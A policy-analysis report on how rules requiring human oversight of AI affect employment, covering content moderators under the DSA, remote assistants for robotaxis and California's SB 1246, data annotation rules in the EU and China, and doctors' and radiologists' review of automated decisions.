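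NetzDG did not lead Twitter to remove more hate speech. Twitter removed hateful tweets in German at no higher a rate than those in languages not covered by such a law. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that this may be because the authorities fined companies for procedural failures rather than for failing to remove posts. Facebook, for example, was fined €2 million for under-reporting the complaints it had received.

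### What the series can show about the mandate

TikTok's moderator numbers fell despite the right to human review of complaints, so that right alone is not enough to prevent a decline. The figures can't show how many moderators TikTok would employ without the DSA. If each complaint takes a minute to review, the company might need about 335 fewer people without the DSA, but that estimate comes from the assumed review time, not from the moderator figures.

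The series also begins too late to show whether the law created jobs. The Act's duties applied to the largest platforms from August 2023, and TikTok's first count is from September, so it already includes any moderators hired in preparation. If TikTok built up its staff to impress regulators and then let it shrink, the series would show only the decline.

As with Article 22 of the GDPR, there is no obvious comparison group within the EU, and platforms don't have to publish similar counts for the rest of the world. Other things changed at the same time. Automated detection improved, which made human review look expensive. Twitter had changed owners in October 2022 and reduced its moderation staff, and Meta relaxed its policies in early 2025. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of moderators even if the law had stayed the same.

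Companies also responded to that law differently. Between 2023 and the second half of 2025, Snapchat's number of Danish-speaking moderators rose from 15 to 56, while TikTok's fell from 27 to 11. The stricter language threshold may explain part of TikTok's fall, but Snapchat's number rose despite it. At least for Danish, company strategy seems to have mattered more than the legal duty.

A better test would compare the number of moderators for EU languages with the number for other languages at the same company, before and after August 2023. If TikTok had kept a larger share of its Polish-speaking moderators than of its Turkish-speaking ones, for example, the DSA would be a plausible reason, provided that use of the app had changed similarly in both languages. Researchers would also need the hours that staff spend on complaints, since this is the only part of moderators' work that Article 20(6)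 prevents companies from fully automating.

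## Driverless vehicles: remote staff, the rules on them and their numbers

A driverless taxi's software requests help when it meets a situation it can't resolve, whereas on social media a person usually steps in because a user has complained. Off-site staff respond to the taxi with guidance, known as *remote assistance*. Companies built these teams mainly because their vehicles need them, and American law has mostly let the companies decide how many people to employ. Their staffing therefore gives some idea of how few overseers a company uses when it chooses the number itself.

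### Advising a vehicle and driving it from a distance

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a delivery van that may be parked or waiting in traffic. The software sends a question to a remote assistant, who might answer that the van is parked or suggest a way round it. The software still steers and brakes, and it can reject the suggestion. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post from Alphabet's robotaxi company, says that assistants respond to specific requests and don't continuously monitor any vehicle. Waymo told Congress in a letter that advice arrives within seconds on average and that the vehicle usually resolves its question without it, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

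A *remote driver*, by contrast, steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. The two jobs can be hard to tell apart. Waymo says it does not use remote driving, but some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. The company says they have done this only in training. Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

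Remote assistants are not in or on the loop in the usual sense, because the vehicle can often carry on without their answer and they aren't watching it. They see only the situations that the software flags as difficult. If it classifies a flooded road as merely wet, it sends no request, and the assistants have no chance to object.

### California's rules

California approved new regulations on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets stricter requirements for remote drivers than for remote assistants. A remote assistant needs a valid driver's licence, plus training and certification for each type of request they answer. A remote driver must also have held a licence for three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault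 crash that hurt anyone, and must have no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. A companion DMV article applies the same requirements to commercial services.

The regulations set no ratio of vehicles to assistants, but a company must describe to the department how it works out the number of assistants it needs at any given time. The regulations also do not say where assistants must work. Companies have to record which jurisdiction issued each assistant's licence, so a Philippine licence appears to be enough.

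State senator Dave Cortese proposed much stricter limits in SB 1246. An early version would have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, and would have required remote assistants to be in the United States and hold a Californian licence, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A later analysis describes an amendment that loosened the ratio to one worker for every five vehicles. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) shows that the ratio had been removed by July.

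Governor Newsom signed the reduced bill on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2028. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires enough staff to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents" for which someone requests remote support, except when a wider telecommunications failure cuts the connection. This is a performance standard, so each company decides how many staff it needs to meet it. Cities can't seek the Act's new $5,000 penalty when remote staff respond slowly, but the DMV can't renew a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

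The rule on location now covers only remote drivers. The Act's preamble says that people "providing remote input" must also be in the United States, but the binding sections don't repeat this. Of the seven companies in a 2026 Senate inquiry, only Waymo used remote staff abroad, and it says they only advise. The rule may therefore bring no existing jobs back to the United States, but it would stop companies from moving remote driving abroad later.

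SB 1246 may do more for jobs on the street. It requires companies to immediately send a *local incident technician* when a vehicle crashes, blocks traffic or needs moving, or when an emergency official asks for one. If a company contracts this work out, the contractor must employ at least 50 technicians or use a towing firm that already works with public authorities. The Assembly committee called the threshold of 50 "seemingly arbitrary" as a safety measure, but noted that the restriction would encourage hiring and contracts with outside firms. The union SEIU California sponsored the bill, and the preamble lists the displacement of transport workers among its concerns.

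### Germany, China and the missing federal standard

Germany made the remote overseer a legal role in its 2021 act on autonomous driving. A vehicle without a driver needs a *technical supervisor*, who can switch it off and can approve a manoeuvre that the system proposes when it can't continue by itself. The supervisor is a human in the loop for those manoeuvres, and so has more formal power than Waymo's assistants. The act as passed doesn't limit how many vehicles one supervisor can oversee or say where supervisors must work. The 2022 ordinance that followed requires them to have a driving licence and a technical degree or comparable training. This requirement can limit hiring as much as a ratio of supervisors to vehicles does, since few engineers want to spend night shifts waiting for a vehicle to need help.

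In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines that let fully driverless taxis use remote safety staff in designated areas if the city government agreed. The guidelines required at least one remote staff member for every three vehicles, the same ratio as in California's first draft. Safety staff also needed the professional qualification for their type of transport.

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on that Senate inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Some states have set some rules of their own. The office's February letter to the companies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) named Florida as the only state that required remote operators to be in the country, but it relied on a 2020 article.

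### How many people Waymo employs to do this

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, consistent with Cortese's complaint that remote operators are responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time. The number of vehicles in service per assistant was probably somewhat lower, because some of the fleet is always charging or under repair.

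The company would need to employ about 410 people to keep 70 on duty around the clock, based on the 5.8 full-time equivalents per post used for the invented lender. This estimate assumes that each assistant works 1,500 productive hours a year, and it would fall to about 310 at 2,000 hours.

According to Markey's report, overseas staff make up half of Waymo's remote assistance workforce, or about 205 people on the higher estimate. They work in two cities in the Philippines, and the American centres are in Arizona and Michigan. The 70 people on duty may not always be split evenly between the two countries. A night shift in Arizona is a day shift in Manila, so the company may well move work between the centres. The team that deals with crashes and emergency services works only in the United States.

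By October, the fleet had grown to 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). At the February ratio, that fleet would need 93 to 105 assistants on duty and roughly 550 to 610 employees. But Waymo has an incentive to raise the number of vehicles per assistant as its software improves, so the workforce may have grown more slowly than the fleet or not at all.

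Waymo's own figures also give a rough upper limit on how much help each ride gets. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, and the vehicles gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is an average of at most about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. If a typical request took 30 seconds, the staff could answer no more than three or four per ride. The real number could be far lower, but only the company's records would show it.

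### Markey's investigation

In February 2026 Senator Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for those records, and all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. This is the most important gap in the evidence on job numbers, because a company whose cars need help once a day can cover many more cars with the same staff than one whose cars need it every few miles. Markey's letter cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened around 30 times a day, but that account dates from 2021, when the technology was much weaker.

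The companies were more open about connection delays, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility had one of the shortest averages, but its worst case was 500 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad.

Markey treats the difference in delay as a reason to keep the work in the country, but the difference, though real, is small. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds and 1.7 metres in 150. That could matter a good deal to someone steering the car, but it matters much less to someone advising a stationary car, who needs several seconds to look at the scene anyway. The research Markey cites on the danger of a 300-millisecond delay is about remote driving, and he acknowledges in his report that nobody has established a dangerous threshold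 for remote assistance.

Markey's strongest evidence concerns the advice that remote assistants give. Every company assured him that its vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The software requests help in situations it can't reliably interpret, which is when it is least able to detect a wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American licence and whether a slow connection played a part, but answers neither question. The case is therefore poor evidence against offshoring, but much better evidence against the assurance that the software will catch bad advice.

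In February, before Markey published his findings, Waymo argued that assistants offer advice and never drive, that the vehicle remains the primary authority for safe operation, and that the quality of the network matters more than distance. It also pointed out that all assistants hold a driver's licence and undergo drug tests and checks of their driving history and criminal record. The licence can be from the country where the assistant works, and Markey objects that passing a test in the Philippines doesn't show knowledge of American traffic law. His criticism seems fair, though a company could meet it by testing its overseas staff on the rules of the cities they serve.

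### Taxi jobs lost and support jobs gained

A robotaxi service also employs people to clean, charge and repair vehicles, answer customers and rescue stranded cars. Leah Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and John Paul Helveston modelled the whole workforce in 2024, using company and regulatory documents, observations of commercial services and interviews with 27 experts. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, reports that in their model, replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76% and shift the wages of the remaining jobs upwards.

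The rise in wages can happen without anyone getting a raise. If a service removes many low-paid driving jobs and keeps its mechanics, average pay goes up even if each mechanic's pay stays the same. The drivers who lose their jobs may not have the skills for the new ones, or live near them.

If a human driver can complete two rides an hour, Waymo's 400,000 rides a week would take the work of about 6,900 full-time drivers. A cut of 57% to 76% would leave between 1,700 and 3,000 frontline jobs. The estimated 410 remote assistants would fill between a seventh and a quarter of these. Most of the other jobs would be physical and local, so harder to send abroad. The comparison is loose, because the model wasn't built around Waymo and some Waymo passengers would otherwise have walked, driven or taken a bus.

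In a 2026 follow-up, Kaplan, Helveston and Zoe Szajnfarber describe how automation splits a taxi driver's tasks among several roles, merges some into new jobs and adds others that exist only to support the system. They give no new headcount. Salvador also cites the International Energy Agency's figure of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025. At Waymo's ratio, a fleet of that size would need about 1,100 remote assistants.

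### What a fixed ratio would change

The ratios that California considered would have made this workforce far larger. The figures in the table hold if the rule counts every vehicle and all of them run day and night.

| Staffing | People on duty per 1,000 vehicles | Full-time equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One assistant for 43 vehicles (Waymo, February 2026) | 23 | about 140 |
| One assistant for five vehicles | 200 | about 1,170 |
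| One assistant for three vehicles | 333 | about 1,950 |
| One driver in each vehicle | 1,000 | about 5,840 |

Under the strictest ratio, Waymo would need about 5,840 remote employees for its 3,000 vehicles. That is not far below the 6,900 drivers in the rough comparison above, and Waymo would still have to pay its cleaners and mechanics. A robotaxi operator facing such a rule would probably run far fewer cars or stay out of the state. Like a lender's decision not to automate, this would do more to protect existing drivers' jobs than to create new ones.

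The extra assistants would also have little to do. If 70 people can answer all of Waymo's requests, 1,000 people would be busy at most 7% of the time on average. They could spend the rest of their time watching the vehicles, and might notice the flooded road that the software had misread. But monitoring is a different job from remote assistance, and people are bad at staying alert when almost nothing goes wrong. A staffing ratio makes sense only if lawmakers also require the staff to monitor the vehicles.

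Another weakness of a ratio is that it doesn't depend on how often the vehicles need help. A company that halved its vehicles' requests for help would still have to keep the same number of assistants, so it would gain less from improving its software. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* also objected that the bill would disrupt rules the DMV had developed through three rounds of public comment.

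The best argument for a required ratio of assistants to vehicles is that companies staff for ordinary days. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo vehicles, and emergency responders who tried to reach driverless vehicle companies waited up to 53 minutes, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. If 1,500 cars needed help at once and each request took two minutes, 70 assistants would need about 43 minutes to handle them all. With one assistant for every three cars, it would take six minutes. The duty to respond immediately, which replaced the ratio in SB 1246, could in principle require just as many people on such a day, depending largely on whether the DMV expects companies to staff for a citywide failure or only for a busy Saturday night.

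### What a domestic-location rule would change

If Waymo's assistants had to work in the United States, the Philippines would lose about 205 jobs, by the estimate above, and the United States would gain up to that many.

Requiring remote assistants to work in the United States would cost much less than requiring a minimum number of assistants per vehicle. If an assistant costs $30 an hour in Arizona and $8 in the Philippines, and half of those on duty are abroad, moving all the work to the United States would add about $6.7 million a year, or roughly 32 cents a ride. Requiring one assistant for every three vehicles, all paid at the American rate, would add about $12 a ride. Waymo could probably afford the first requirement, but the second might put it out of business.

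Even a location rule that costs the company little gives it a stronger reason to reduce the number of assistants, because each one it does without then saves an American wage. Offshoring is also an unusually bipartisan concern in Congress. Markey is a Democrat, and the Republican representative Buddy Carter separately asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. Both men mainly cite safety and national security. If lawmakers want to protect American jobs, the local technicians in SB 1246 are a better model, because work such as towing a car can't be done from abroad.

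## Data annotation: what the law asks for and what it does to jobs

Robotaxi software can tell a delivery van from a cyclist partly because people have drawn boxes around thousands of vans and cyclists in recorded images. Annotators do this work long before a car on the road needs help from a remote assistant, and much of it would exist without regulation. One way to tell whether a law creates annotation work is to ask whether the developer would stop buying labels if the law were repealed. A robotaxi company would still buy most of its labels because its cars couldn't drive without them, but a company that labels 5,000 extra test cases only because it expects a regulator to ask for them would no longer have a reason to do so.

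### How a law could lead to annotation work

The law creates annotation work most directly by requiring good training data. If the data has to be accurate and representative, a developer may need to correct old labels or label new examples from groups that the data leaves out. The amount of work depends on where the labels come from. A credit-scoring system learns mainly from repayment records, which already show who missed payments, whereas a system that finds tumours on scans needs radiologists to outline the tumours in its training images.

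Testing also takes labels, because a developer can't count a system's errors without knowing the right answers. Suppose a provider of CV-screening software asks recruiters to judge a sample of applications and compares their answers with the software's. The number of applications it needs is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the expected error rate and *d* is the margin of error at 95% confidence. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, the provider needs about 1,825 applications. To test for bias with the same precision across two sexes and four age bands, it needs that many for each of the eight groups, or 14,600. If two recruiters each spend three minutes on every application, the labelling takes 1,460 hours, or about a year's work for one full-time employee. The provider can use the same test for all its customers, so, unlike review, this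 work doesn't grow with the number of decisions.

Monitoring after release adds a smaller, steadier amount of work. If two recruiters check 400 live decisions a month at the same pace, the provider needs 480 hours of work a year, about a third of a full-time job.

Human review can also reduce the demand for annotators. The hypothetical lender's 33 officers confirm or override 300,000 refusals a year, and the software company could use each decision as a training label. If it would otherwise have paid annotators to spend three minutes on each file, the officers' work would replace that of ten annotators. But the labels may be poor, because the officers saw the score before deciding, and a label that agrees with the system may only reflect their automation bias. The officers also never reviewed the applications that the system approved.

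### Article 10 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out the AI Act's data rules for high-risk systems. Providers must have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and testing data, including for "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Providers must also look for gaps and harmful biases in the data, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a lender's overrides go back into training.

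Article 10 does not require people to label data. A provider could have a language model label all its payslips and still comply, as long as it managed the process properly and the labels were good enough. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the finished system, but it does not govern who prepares the data. Systems that don't learn from data have to meet the data rules only for their test sets.

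Article 10 probably matters most for companies that have never checked their labels. If such a provider finds that its annotators disagreed on one payslip in ten, it may pay for a second round of labelling, while a provider that already measures disagreement may only have to write down what it does. Article 10 largely doesn't cover the companies that buy the most annotation, because the general-purpose models behind chatbots come under a separate chapter of the Act.

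Article 10 requires providers to document their labelling procedures, but a record of how a model labelled the data could satisfy that duty as well as a record of how people did. Annotation suppliers, which have a commercial interest in the article, give it more weight. Humans in the Loop, for example, tells customers that the article names six operations they have to document, and that most teams underestimate this requirement.

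Like Article 14, Article 10 applies from December 2027 at the earliest. It can't have required any of the annotation that companies bought in 2025 or 2026, though some companies may have been preparing for it.

### China's rules for annotators and checkers

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) regulate annotation more directly. They have applied since 15 August 2023 to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If such a company labels data during development, Article 8 requires it to write clear and workable labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels, check a sample for accuracy and train its annotators. It must also explain its labelling rules to regulators when they inspect it.

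English translations differ on whether these duties cover only work done by hand. One reads "when manual tagging is conducted", while the version held by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, reads "where data labeling is performed". The second, broader wording is closer to the final Chinese text, which omits the word "manual" used in an earlier draft. Under both wordings, the duties apply only to companies that choose to label data.

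The details are in GB/T 45674-2025, a national standard published by China's market regulator that took effect on 1 November 2025. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, officials planned the standard to support Article 8 and gave it a working title that referred to "manual labeling". The final text, *生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (国家市场监督管理总局, 2025), defines annotation as work done either by hand or by automated means.

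The standard divides annotation staff into four roles. Annotators produce the labels, reviewers check them, arbitrators settle disagreements and supervisors inspect the whole process. No one may both label and review in the same task. All staff must pass an exam on safety and the labelling rules before starting, and again at intervals or when the rules change substantially. An inspector can check the separation of roles from the platform's logs, so it is much easier to enforce than the AI Act's requirement to give overseers "necessary support".

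The standard requires the most human work for *safety annotation*, which trains a model to respond safely to risky requests, such as one for pirated software. At least one reviewer must approve every safety label, and if more than 5% fail the safety check, the company must discard the whole batch. For other labels, people must check a sample from each batch, but the standard sets no sample size. Software may check any labels first if people then check its results, for example by sampling.

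The standard recommends that at least 3% of a company's labelled examples be safety examples, with at least 200 for each main type of risk. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance site, counts 31 types in a companion standard, so a company preparing 200,000 labelled examples would need about 6,200 safety examples to meet both recommendations.

| Work on 200,000 examples | Assumption | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
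| Reviewers approve each safety example | 6,200 at two minutes | 207 |
| People check a sample of the rest | 1% at two minutes | 65 |
| People write and label everything | 200,000 at five minutes | 16,667 |

The checks that the standard expressly reserves for people take about 270 hours, or less than a fifth of one full-time post. Producing all the examples by hand would take eleven posts. The standard also has a general provision that reviewers should check the annotators' results. If that means checking every label, the work would take about 6,700 hours, or between four and five posts.

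The standard is also legally voluntary, as the "T" in its number indicates, but regulators may still expect companies to follow it to comply with Article 8. According to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the companion standard is meant to support the registration, testing and evaluation of generative AI services, and it suggests using the two standards together.

### Annotation jobs in China

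China publishes the clearest employment figures for annotation. In 2024 its government chose seven cities to develop the industry: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), an industry report by the state research institute CAICT (中国信息通信研究院), gives the figures for March 2025. *我国已建成高质量数据集总量超500PB* (王, 2025) gives those for September, and *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the latest.

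| Date | Annotation workers in the seven cities | Annotation firms | Data annotated (petabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 58,000 | 223 | 17 |
| End of September 2025 | 85,000 | 362 | not given |
| End of June 2026 | about 140,000 | not given | over 119 |

Employment in these cities therefore rose about 2.4-fold in 15 months. The count includes firms that the cities attracted from elsewhere, so some of the increase may be jobs that moved within China. It also doesn't separate full-time from part-time workers, and it comes from officials whose programme looks better when the count is higher.

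Jobs also grew outside the seven cities. The southwestern province of Guizhou had more than 10,000 annotators by December 2025, according to the news site 环球网. One firm there, which labels road scenes for self-driving cars, had hired 300 people in about half a year and expected to pass 1,000 in 2026. Its manager said the firm chose Guizhou for its supply of workers, their moderate cost and the province's 53,000 graduates a year in subjects related to big data. The generative AI rules don't apply to the firm's main product, because recognising objects on the road isn't generating content for the public.

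The Chinese government wants annotation jobs and pays to attract them. CAICT's report describes a national target of more than 20% annual growth to 2027, and Baoding includes annotation in its subsidised job training. The policy behind the target is the planning agency's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2024). CSET's translators read it as a plan for a high-tech industry with educated staff, rather than one that relies on many badly paid workers.

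In August 2026 officials announced that the programme would add pilots in 32 more cities, for a total of 39, in fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and robotics (MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026)). At a meeting on 27 October, they asked the cities to find out which datasets companies will need, according to 钛媒体's *国家数据局召开数据标注先行先试工作座谈会*. They also want networks of expert annotators in each industry. CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026), a translation of a related draft policy, presents data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI. The government pays for annotation because it wants better AI, so the jobs this creates come from industrial policy rather than from a rule that obliges companies to check their data.

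### General annotators lose work while specialists gain it

American companies began to cut general annotators in 2025. In July, Scale AI, one of the largest annotation companies, laid off about 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors. Its chief executive said it had expanded too fast. In September, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had dismissed about 500 of the roughly 1,500 people who labelled data for its chatbot. xAI told staff that it would rely less on generalists and increase its team of specialists tenfold. The same month, Wired reported that the contractor GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who rated answers from Google's AI products.

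The growth since then has been in work that needs professional knowledge. Mercor, founded in 2023, first matched software engineers with employers. It changed its business after AI developers kept asking for professionals to produce training data, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature article. Mercor reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If each works ten hours a week, which is only a guess, they do the work of about 10,400 full-time employees.

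The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar staff to teach their own jobs to AI models by writing detailed marking schemes for scoring the models' attempts. Developers want these schemes, the article explains, because nobody has an automatic test for a good financial analysis or a good advertisement, whereas a computer can test whether code runs, so models can learn programming by trial and error.

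Katya (a pseudonym), one of the workers in the Chinese article, had lost content marketing work to AI. She answered an advertisement for writing work that paid from $45 an hour. At Mercor she joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and long lists of criteria for a good answer. She was saving for the deposit on a flat when the project stopped after two days. A supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled.

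Her background seems common. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. So some of these "new" jobs go to people who have already lost better ones to AI or a weak job market.

General work pays less. Wired reported that GlobalLogic paid raters it employed directly $28 to $32 an hour, while raters hired through other firms earned $18 to $22 for similar tasks. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes American data workers' low wages, unpaid training and time spent waiting for tasks.

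Johnson (2026), in *AI Still Needs Humans. These Jobs Prove It*, lists much higher salaries of $91,000 to $130,000 for annotators and $105,000 to $189,000 for specialists in fields such as medicine and law. Johnson gives no source for these figures and acknowledges that many of the roles are part-time or contract work, with the pay converted into annual salaries. Someone paid $45 an hour would have to work more than 2,000 hours a year to earn $91,000, but Katya's first project lasted two days.

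Johnson also repeats a forecast that the data-labelling market will grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $17 billion by 2030. Such forecasts are best treated as marketing. Even if this one came true, a company that sold labels made by its own software would add to the market's revenue without hiring any annotators.

### How far models have replaced annotators

Models could already do some annotation well in 2023. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than online crowd workers at sorting tweets and news articles into categories, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The tasks were short and simple, like the work that general annotators have been losing.

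In August 2025, CAICT reported that annotation in China was still mainly manual. It considered full automation efficient, but said that a person still needed to check complex or very precise work. It highlighted the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had trained its R1 model on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. DeepSeek generated and filtered much of this data automatically, with feedback from experts, and CAICT concluded that such methods reduce demand for traditional annotation.

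The Chinese figures are consistent with that. Between March 2025 and June 2026, the volume of annotated data rose about sevenfold while the workforce rose 2.4-fold, so the volume per worker nearly tripled. CAICT says automated production lines make annotation three to five times faster. But the volume is measured in petabytes, which is a poor measure of work because a few minutes of video can take up more space than a large collection of labelled text. If the cities moved from text to video, the volume per worker could have risen as much without any automation.

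GlobalLogic's raters may have helped to replace themselves. Internal documents seen by Wired suggested that the company was using their ratings to train a system that would rate answers automatically. The documents are evidence of a plan, but they don't show that the system took over the dismissed raters' work.

Some buyers still require people to do the work. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that contractors helping to train OpenAI's models lost their jobs in September 2026 for using AI tools to do it. The agencies manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such AI use. A developer that pays for a person's judgement gains little from an answer its own model could have produced. The case also makes headcounts a less reliable measure of how much human work AI has replaced, since some people still on the payroll had already handed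 part of their work to a model.

A legal duty of data quality can speed up the replacement of annotators by models. Suppose annotators label 92% of payslips correctly and a model labels 97% correctly for much less money. A provider that must make its data as free of errors as possible then has a legal as well as a financial reason to choose the model. If lawmakers want people to do the labelling, they have to require it explicitly, as China's standard does for the approval of safety labels.

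The case for using human annotators is stronger for test data. Suppose a CV-screening system gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong, and the provider uses a similar model to label the test data. If that model makes the same mistake on 50 of them, the test will show an error rate of 5% instead of 10%. Human recruiters are less likely to share the system's mistakes. The Act doesn't require human test labels, but a careful provider might buy them anyway, and a regulator could reasonably ask a provider why it hadn't.

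### Whether regulation explains any of the change

None of these sources attributes a rise or fall in annotation jobs to a rule on data quality or human oversight. CAICT, which comes closest, attributes the industry's growth to demand from large AI models and to government support. It also calls legal compliance a firm requirement, but its examples are removing personal details from data and restricting access to it. That work mostly goes to security engineers, and it makes annotation more expensive.

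The explanations for the American changes are commercial. Scale AI had hired too many people, xAI wanted specialists instead of generalists, and Mercor's customers needed a way to score work that a computer couldn't test. Johnson's article argues that AI will always need human labour but doesn't mention regulation as a reason.

The timing also gives little support to the idea that the law caused the job growth. The seven Chinese cities added about 4,500 annotation workers a month between March and September 2025, before the annotation standard took effect, and about 6,100 a month from then until June 2026. The monthly growth rate fell slightly, from 6.6% to 5.7%. A standard that required many more checkers should have raised that rate, unless companies had hired them in advance or automation had offset the effect. The 2023 measures could have created some jobs earlier, but the worker count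 begins 19 months after they took effect.

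## Review added to existing jobs in medicine, hiring and public services

Most people who have to check an AI system's output already have another job. A radiologist reads scans, a job centre clerk interviews claimants and a warehouse manager runs a shift. A law that requires them to review a system usually adds to their work without creating a new post. This affects how long the review takes, how much authority the reviewer has in practice and who is liable when something goes wrong.

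### Doctors who sign insurance denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses to pay it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used a system called PxDx to compare each claim with a list of tests and the illnesses it accepted as reasons for them. Claims that didn't match the list went to the company's medical directors, who could refuse them in batches with an electronic signature. Internal documents showed that these doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

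At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours. The table shows the work that a year of refusals at the same rate would create, using the 1,500 productive hours per employee from the earlier examples. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal, but the times for appeals and for a full reading are assumptions.

| Doctors' task | Time per case | Full-time equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
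| Signing every refusal | 1.2 seconds | 0.4 |
| Answering appeals against 5% of refusals | 30 minutes | 30 |
| Reading every claim before refusing it | 10 minutes | 200 |

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. That may overstate the number of jobs at stake, because Cigna could instead have paid some claims without review, as it did with every claim for a certain nerve test before 2014. When it added the test to the PxDx list, it expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. Even at $200 each, manual reviews would have cost more than they saved. If the law had required Cigna's doctors to read these files, the company would probably have gone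 back to paying the claims, which would have helped patients without adding jobs for doctors.

The lawsuits that followed have not established how long the doctors spent. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. By Cigna's account too, the doctors did not need the patient's full medical record.

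In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action against Cigna over its use of algorithms to deny health claims continue. Cigna had argued that it complied with its health plans because doctors used the system. The judge found that the plans' wording did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He decided only whether the claims were plausible, and he dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. By August 2026 two named patients remained in the case. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed giving the two sides until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action.

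The newer state insurance laws, California's SB 1120 and Washington's SB 5395, set no minimum review time per claim. California already required licensed professionals to make refusals based on medical necessity when Cigna was using PxDx, and the patients accuse the company of breaking that older rule. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". SB 1120 closes that possible gap by also covering other software tools that insurers use to judge medical necessity.

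### Fewer mammogram readings by people

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women tested whether AI could take over some of that work. Researchers randomly assigned each woman either to the usual two readings or to a group whose mammograms AI software first scored for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

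Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using the software found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that using the software cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

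A radiologist still read every mammogram, so there was always a human in the loop. The software mainly replaced second readings by radiologists. A rule requiring two human readers for every woman would have preserved that work but kept a method that found fewer cancers. Two radiologists using the software on every mammogram might do even better, but the trial did not test this.

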